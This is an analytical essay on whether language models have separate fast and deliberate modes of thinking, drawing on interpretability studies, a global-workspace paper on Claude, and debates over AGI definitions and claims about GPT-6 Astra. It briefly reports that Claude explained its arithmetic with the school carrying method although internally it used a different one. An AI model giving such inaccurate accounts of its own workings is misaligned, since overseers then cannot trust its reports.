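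Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while imitation can teach it new ones. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the hybrid gets a great deal of help with timing. Its success shows that it can use behaviours such as checking its work when cued at the right moments. On the two harder sets of problems, the hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap for the larger models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so those models may have learned more than timing.

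The conclusion may not carry over to well-known reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1 with both worked examples and reinforcement learning, and QwQ, which was trained with a similar mixture, looks more like the distilled models in these results. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor recovery for distilled models could reflect a weakness in their method of finding directions. Still, both kinds of training change how one network continues a text, without adding a second system.

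### When it pays to think

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask why a system trained only on rewards should ever learn to think. A thought earns nothing and changes nothing in the outside world, and it delays the reward. In their model, a system can either act or change its "thought state", an internal condition that affects what it does next. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a later reward by a discount γ, a number below 1. Training will then favour a thought only if

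γ × (value after the thought) > (value of acting now)

If γ is 0.9 and acting now is worth 0.5, a thought that raises the value to 0.8 is worthwhile, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A thought that raises it to 0.55 isn't, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. So thinking can emerge only if the system already contains a better way of acting that a thought can call up. Reward can then teach the system to use it.

In one example, a system in a corridor starts out walking away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of learning, it switches to the useful thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks to the goal without thinking first. Hanna and Corrado prove that a perfect policy in their model never thinks. This resembles how people stop deliberating about things they have practised.

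That result assumes that the system could learn the best action for every situation directly. If a problem needs more successive steps than one forward pass allows, no amount of training will teach a language model to answer it directly, so even a very good model would need a trace for it.

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet their condition by asking them to add several four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was right 5% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 96% of the time when it also contained the partial sums. All 11 models tested did better with the partial sums. But the researchers supplied these themselves, and the last partial sum left only one addition to do. The test shows that models can use correct intermediate results, but not that they would produce them.

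A small experiment without language is more convincing. Networks first learned to walk to one corner of a grid after signal A and to the opposite corner after signal B. They then had to visit both corners in order, with a reward only at the end. Networks that could produce the signals themselves learned this much faster than those that couldn't. They produced A, walked to the first corner, then produced B and walked to the other. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task. This simple form of planning came from two automatic habits and a way of triggering them.

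### Building two systems on purpose

If deliberation needed its own system, a model with a separate module for it should have an advantage. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which one network writes the text and another, the coprocessor, sends it messages as lists of numbers rather than words. They compared this design with a single network given the same number of extra slots for its own internal working.

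The table compares the single network with the best split design, in which the researchers trained both halves together. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and ProsQA tests chains of logical connections.

| Starting model | Test | Single network | Split design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8K | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-3 | GSM8K | 38.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen-3 | ProsQA | 99.5% | 99.5% |

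The split design had about twice as many parameters, which makes the single network's close results impressive. But the single network was five points behind on GSM8K with GPT-2, and on five general benchmarks with Qwen-3 it averaged 40.7% against the split design's 49.4%. Both models were also very small, with 124 million and 600 million parameters respectively.

The coprocessor's messages largely duplicated one another, even though a real division of labour should have made them different. When Coda-Forno and colleagues added a penalty for similar messages, accuracy with 16 messages rose from 51.1% to 62.6% on a task that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. But the penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and didn't help on GSM8K. So building two modules doesn't automatically produce two kinds of thinking, although training can force some specialisation when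 that helps with the task.

### Steps inside a fast answer

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's fast answers are simple associations and that real steps occur only in a written trace. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), the study traced hidden multi-step reasoning in the model. Anthropic's researchers built a more interpretable stand-in for the network, used it to map how internal features influenced one another, and then changed some of those features in the real model to test the map.

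When Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate result within a single forward pass, without writing it down.

The study also looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and the method it actually used from being trained to predict correct sums.

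The fast mode thus includes both successive steps, as in the Dallas example, and parallel ones, as in the sum. A fast answer can even depend on an intermediate result, as the functionalist's definition of reasoning requires. But the method has serious limits. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a good map leaves out part of what the model does.

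### A workspace in the network

The best evidence for some kind of divide inside a model comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The paper starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning only when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

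They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out which words a model is ready to say at a given point. The researchers measured how a small change to a token's list of numbers at one layer affects the final layer's lists, for that token and later ones. They averaged the effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t for t′ ≥ t

where h_l,t is the list at layer l for token t. They then used the average to translate a list into scores for words:

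lens(h_l) = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own fixed table for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out concepts the model could mention in many situations, not just words it is about to write.

Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The researchers use the term J-space for what such small combinations of directions can represent. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

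In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude said it had thought of rugby. They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, and changed each part by the same amount. Changing the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Changing the outside part did so in only 5%, although that part contained about 93% of the variation. When they also prevented the change from spreading into the J-space, the rate fell from 5% to zero.

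This isn't very surprising by itself, because the researchers designed the lens to find directions that affect what the model says, and those directions ought to affect its reports. The same directions also take part in silent work, which is more surprising. In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers, while Claude wrote only the sentence.

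Other processing doesn't seem to use the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the task was to predict that word, Claude chose "unacceptable", and the lens never showed "adjective". When the task was to name the part of speech, the lens showed "adjective" at three places in the same passage. Claude applied the grammar in both cases but named the part of speech only when the task required it. People also use adjectives correctly without thinking of the word "adjective".

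The researchers report that when they suppress the J-space, Claude can still speak fluently, understand its input and draw many simple inferences, but struggles with more complex reasoning. Similarly, giving people a memory task disrupts their deliberate thinking more than their automatic thinking. In both cases, difficult tasks tend to suffer first from almost any damage, so losing them doesn't prove that they depend on a separate process. The case for a separate process would be much stronger if damage elsewhere could disrupt fluent speech and leave complex reasoning intact.

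The researchers acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An idea that takes several words to express, or that has no name, could play a part in reasoning without the lens detecting it. The likeness to the brain is also limited, because information in the brain's workspace circulates between regions, whereas in Claude it moves in one direction through the layers of a forward pass. It is unclear whether anything in the model matches the sudden competition by which information is thought to enter the human workspace.

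Anthropic was studying its own model, so outside scrutiny is important. According to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and that the study changed partly in response. This exchange probably improved the study, but it isn't the same as an independent team repeating the experiments.

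The workspace study supports a real difference between automatic and more deliberate processing, at least in Claude. But this differs from the distinction between answering at once and writing a trace. Claude used the J-space to work out 3² − 2 without writing any steps, and writing a long trace must also involve a lot of automatic processing, such as choosing a grammatical word. Turning thinking on gives the same network more passes, with its earlier results available as text, rather than switching the model to another system. Each pass can combine both kinds of processing.

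This is closer to Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberate thinking than to the popular contrast between fast and slow, because it distinguishes tasks by whether they need a limited store of usable information. It is also compatible with much of what one-process theorists say, since a single network contains the store and everything that reads from it. It remains unclear how the internal store and the written trace are related. Researchers could suppress the J-space while a model works through a problem in writing. If writing the steps restored its accuracy, the text could substitute for the J-space. If accuracy stayed low, even the written steps would depend on the J-space.

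## What thinking modes show about readiness for AGI

Some people see reasoning models as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI means an AI with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Earlier language models had only fast thinking.
2. General intelligence needs deliberate thinking too.
3. Reasoning models can think deliberately.
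4. Therefore AGI is near, or already here.

### A necessary part is not the whole

Earlier models could already do more than fast thinking. They could write out their steps when a prompt showed them how, and Claude 3.5 Haiku could name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, without writing that step down. Reinforcement learning seems largely to have made such abilities more reliable. That made a great difference in practice, but it didn't add a kind of thinking that earlier models lacked entirely.

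General intelligence needs deliberate thinking, if deliberate thinking means being able to solve problems in which each step depends on the last. Someone who couldn't track five cups through a long series of swaps, even with pen and paper, would lack an ability most adults have. This example doesn't show that the steps have to be written down or resemble human thinking.

Reasoning models meet this requirement at least some of the time. On the cup problem, the accuracy of small models that had learned to write traces fell to chance when researchers erased the traces. On ordinary benchmark problems, much of a trace has little effect on the answer.

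Even if nobody disputed any of this, it would show at most that deliberate thinking is necessary for AGI, and the conclusion follows only if it is also sufficient. A car needs an engine, but an engine isn't nearly a car if nobody has built the wheels. Deliberate thinking would be sufficient if earlier models already had everything else AGI requires, but Bengio, LeCun and others deny that they did.

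Finding a necessary part does make the whole more likely. If every AGI can deliberate (D), then

P(AGI | D) = P(AGI) / P(D)

Suppose someone assumes that any AGI must be able to deliberate, and gives a new model a 5% chance of being an AGI and a 50% chance of being able to deliberate. If she learns that the model can deliberate, she should raise the 5% to 10%. If she had already been 90% sure that the model could deliberate, she should raise the 5% only to about 5.6%. To say that AGI is near, she would also need to know what is still missing and how long it will take to build.

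OpenAI seems to have regarded reasoning as an early stage. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown staff a five-level scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help with invention) and organisations (AI that can do the work of a whole organisation). OpenAI reportedly placed itself on the first level and close to the second, and it released o1 two months later. Although the scale was a company's plan rather than a tested theory, it put three levels above reasoning.

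### One claim, several verdicts

Whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted definitions into families by what they count as an achievement. He then used each family to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The last column of the table is an interpretation and doesn't come from his study.

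| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim | Where deliberate thinking would help |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Holds | Higher scores on hard problems |
| Place in a classification of capabilities | Doesn't hold | One capability among several |
| Profile on tests of human abilities | Doesn't hold | Reasoning, but not long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Doesn't hold | Working out the rules of an unfamiliar task |
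| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence on jobs | Longer tasks with less supervision |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague to test | No yes-or-no answer | Doesn't apply |

So the same evidence can support opposite answers, and more evidence won't settle the matter if people are measuring different things. Even a simple phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, tasks or conditions.

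The verdicts are less secure than the general point. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and he says others still need to apply the method independently. He also relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC's newer benchmark of unfamiliar games, so the verdict on learning new skills may be out of date.

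He also asks who sets the definition and who benefits from it. An announcement that AGI has arrived can raise a company's value or trigger regulation. A company's definition can be right even if the company profits from it, but it makes a poor public standard unless someone independent can check and revise it.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scores. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. It defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most major IQ tests, with each ability worth 10% of the total. An AI that passes every test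 scores 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

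On-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems that habits and learned schemas alone can't solve, is closest to deliberate thinking. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and judging what other people know, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures adaptation by having people work out an unstated rule from being told whether each choice was right.

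Reasoning contributed 7 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Mathematics contributed another 6, and deliberate thinking probably helped there too. But seeing and hearing together contributed 10, and those gains had little to do with longer chains of thought. GPT-5 also ran in its "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT automatically sets the amount of thinking, so the scores don't isolate the effect of deliberation.

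GPT-4's zero for reasoning means that it earned no marks on these particular tests. It may still have been able to draw some inferences. The score looks harsh because a version of GPT-4 solved nearly all the puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, though perhaps by using a learned formula.

The zeros for long-term memory storage are easier to understand. The tests measure whether a system can remember new information after a delay, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a novel draft from yesterday. A longer chain of thought doesn't help if the system no longer has the information.

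Weighting every ability equally is a choice, and different weights would change how much progress the scores show. If reasoning counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-4 would score 15% and GPT-5 about 63%. That gap would be much larger than the one under equal weights, but GPT-5 would still be well short of 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models. A 2026 model such as Astra would presumably score higher on adaptation, because it did well at the unfamiliar games, which also require players to infer unstated rules. Its memory score is harder to guess because it might depend on whether the testers count notes that the surrounding software saves between conversations.

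### What one zero does

An average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system without long-term memory isn't general, however good its mathematics. He replaces the ordinary average of the n ability scores s_i with a generalised mean:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Each s_i runs from 0 to 100, and the exponent p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean.

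A system with two abilities, one at 100 and the other at 0, scores 50 at p = 1. At p = 0.5 it scores ((10 + 0)/2)² = 25, and at p = 0, which gives the geometric mean, it scores √(100 × 0) = 0. Fourati's overall score averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

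Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the 57% in the table of ten abilities. The 16% at p = 0 is a more important oddity. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula always works. With ten abilities, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the score to 8%, so the score depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with GPT-5.

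The geometric mean still shows the effect of a bottleneck clearly. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100 and its other published scores stayed the same, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%. If its reasoning score rose from 70 to 100 instead, the average would also reach 60%, but the geometric mean would stay at zero. By this measure, better deliberate thinking can't bring a system closer to AGI while its memory storage score is zero.

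This standard is probably too strict for general intelligence. Fourati defends it by pointing out that people's abilities depend on one another and that extreme imbalances usually go with serious impairment. But a person with severe amnesia who cannot store new memories may still converse, solve puzzles and make sensible choices. Her geometric mean would be zero, yet few people would say she has no general intelligence. She might well be unable to live or work alone, so the measure seems better suited to assessing independence than cognition.

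Fourati also supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% for one version and 10% for another. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles a model solves to match a score expressed as a percentage of an ideal mind.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of averaging by giving no single score. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Deliberate thinking involves at least three of them, because executive functions include planning and metacognition includes monitoring one's own thinking.

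One proposal is to give people and AI systems the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. The people should be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each faculty, the testers would report the share of people whom the system outperforms. A system that beats most people at nine faculties but falls below the median on the tenth would show a significant weakness.

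Beating the median in all ten is hard. If the ten were unrelated, only (1/2)^10, or about one person in a thousand, would manage it. They are related, so the real share would be larger, but many intelligent adults would still miss the median in at least one. The standard is reasonable for finding weaknesses but too strict as a minimum for general intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. A high reasoning score would therefore not show whether a written trace produced the answers. They also want to test whole systems, including any tools, and accept that a model's apparent intelligence will then depend on the software around it. Astra, for example, scored differently on the same games with and without its own form of memory.

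The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build better tests. DeepMind's earlier scale, Levels of AGI, does rate existing systems, and according to Aguilera Briones, it places leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI".

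### "Human-level" in Nature

In a February 2026 commentary in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego claimed that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they take general intelligence to mean breadth across many domains and real depth within them. They say it does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human way of working or superhuman ability, because individual people lack most of these too.

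They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the kind Turing's test examines. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They think leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

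Long reasoning clearly helped models win olympiad medals, but this argument doesn't depend on the slow mode, because Chen and his co-authors would accept the medals as evidence however the models had won them. They also think a system can be intelligent even if it never starts anything by itself. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked.

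Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that their test is circular. Engineers build language models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so those signs can't serve as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation, but a much weaker reason to discount a correct proof or a working program, because training a system to get things right doesn't make its right answers fake. Salvaggio largely accepts this for code, where a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to tell from one that can.

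The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point in the comments on Daily Nous. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows many people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, we may reasonably ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person whose brain works like ours. This answers the charge that asking for more is mere bias, though it doesn't prove that the machine is unintelligent.

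In *AI and the human mind* (2026), Alfredo Vannacci objects that the commentary treats people and models as equally mysterious. He argues that we know how models work, since they statistically optimise the prediction of tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any intelligence. But knowing what a network's training rewards doesn't tell us how it adds 36 and 59. He also asks for evidence that a system's behaviour can't be fully explained by its known mechanism, a test that people would fail too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

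Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the commentary confuses success on tests with the flexible, reliable competence that "AGI" originally meant. They cite an experiment on judging whether news sources are trustworthy. Models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria, and they stayed confident when people withheld judgment because there was little evidence. That confidence is useful evidence that models judge poorly under uncertainty. The different criteria matter less, because Chen and his co-authors never claimed that models think as people do.

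They also cite as evidence an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that few companies profit much from it. However, an intelligent system could still have little effect on the whole economy if it were too expensive, too risky or too new to be widely adopted.

Critics also object to the commentary's wording. The commentary's definition describes a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, also in the comments on Daily Nous, points out that the commentary later dismisses tasks involving a body as an anthropocentric requirement, although its own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. A system could have broad intelligence of its own without being able to do nearly everything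 people can. The commentary makes a fairly good case for broad intelligence and a weaker one for AGI in that demanding sense.

### Astra and the claims that followed

The argument became more public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. He was praising a model trained on his own company's hardware, and he mentioned that the training had used more than 100,000 units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

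OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task when operating a computer, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are impressive, but they don't show that Astra meets the definition, because they don't measure how it compares with people across most jobs.

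Astra's results on unfamiliar games are better evidence of general ability, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI because the games, unlike real life, are closed worlds with fixed rules.

Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, though he called the model impressive and took its compact symbolic descriptions of the games as support for his long campaign for symbolic models of the world. He doubted that the ability would carry over to open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten tasks and said that an AI completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two. This is a critic's estimate, not a test result, but unlike Huang's statement, it refers to a standard that others can apply.

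Claims about "AI" in general can also combine the achievements of different systems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of OpenAI's progress, but it can't be credited to Astra alone.

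By November, people were making similar claims about newer models. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. It calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In one trial, the model had to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues. The work was long and varied, but producing a plan and some issues doesn't show that the model can run a profitable business.

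On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. Neither outlet mentions an independent check of the proof. A correct proof would be extraordinary evidence of mathematical ability, but LeCun's objection would still apply to any definition that includes physical skill.

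### Doing the work and having the mind

OpenAI's definition concerns what a system can do in a job, which is a separate matter from whether it has cognition. One widely used measure of readiness for work is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

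P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As an invented example, suppose h is 10 hours and b is 1. The model would succeed at half of 10-hour tasks and 80% of 2.5-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about six minutes or less. So a horizon of 10 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for a working day.

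The tasks also sample only a limited range of work. Most involve software or similar problems whose results testers can score, and few depend on colleagues, changing instructions or years of knowledge about one company. Very long tasks are especially scarce, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A system could be ready for a lot of work without having cognition. Block's conversation machine, if anyone could build it, would answer customers' questions perfectly by looking up each reply. Ordinary software already runs payroll, and few people think it has a mind. A system with a long time horizon is very unlikely to be a simple lookup table, but that doesn't settle what else cognition might require.

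Conversely, a model might reason well about every problem it receives and still be too slow, expensive or unreliable to employ. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia can reason but be unable to hold most jobs.

Whether a system is fit for use also depends on what it tends to do, which Burnell and colleagues treat separately from its cognitive abilities. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science. Such concerns can make a model unready for work even if it reasons well, and better reasoning could make an untrustworthy system more dangerous.
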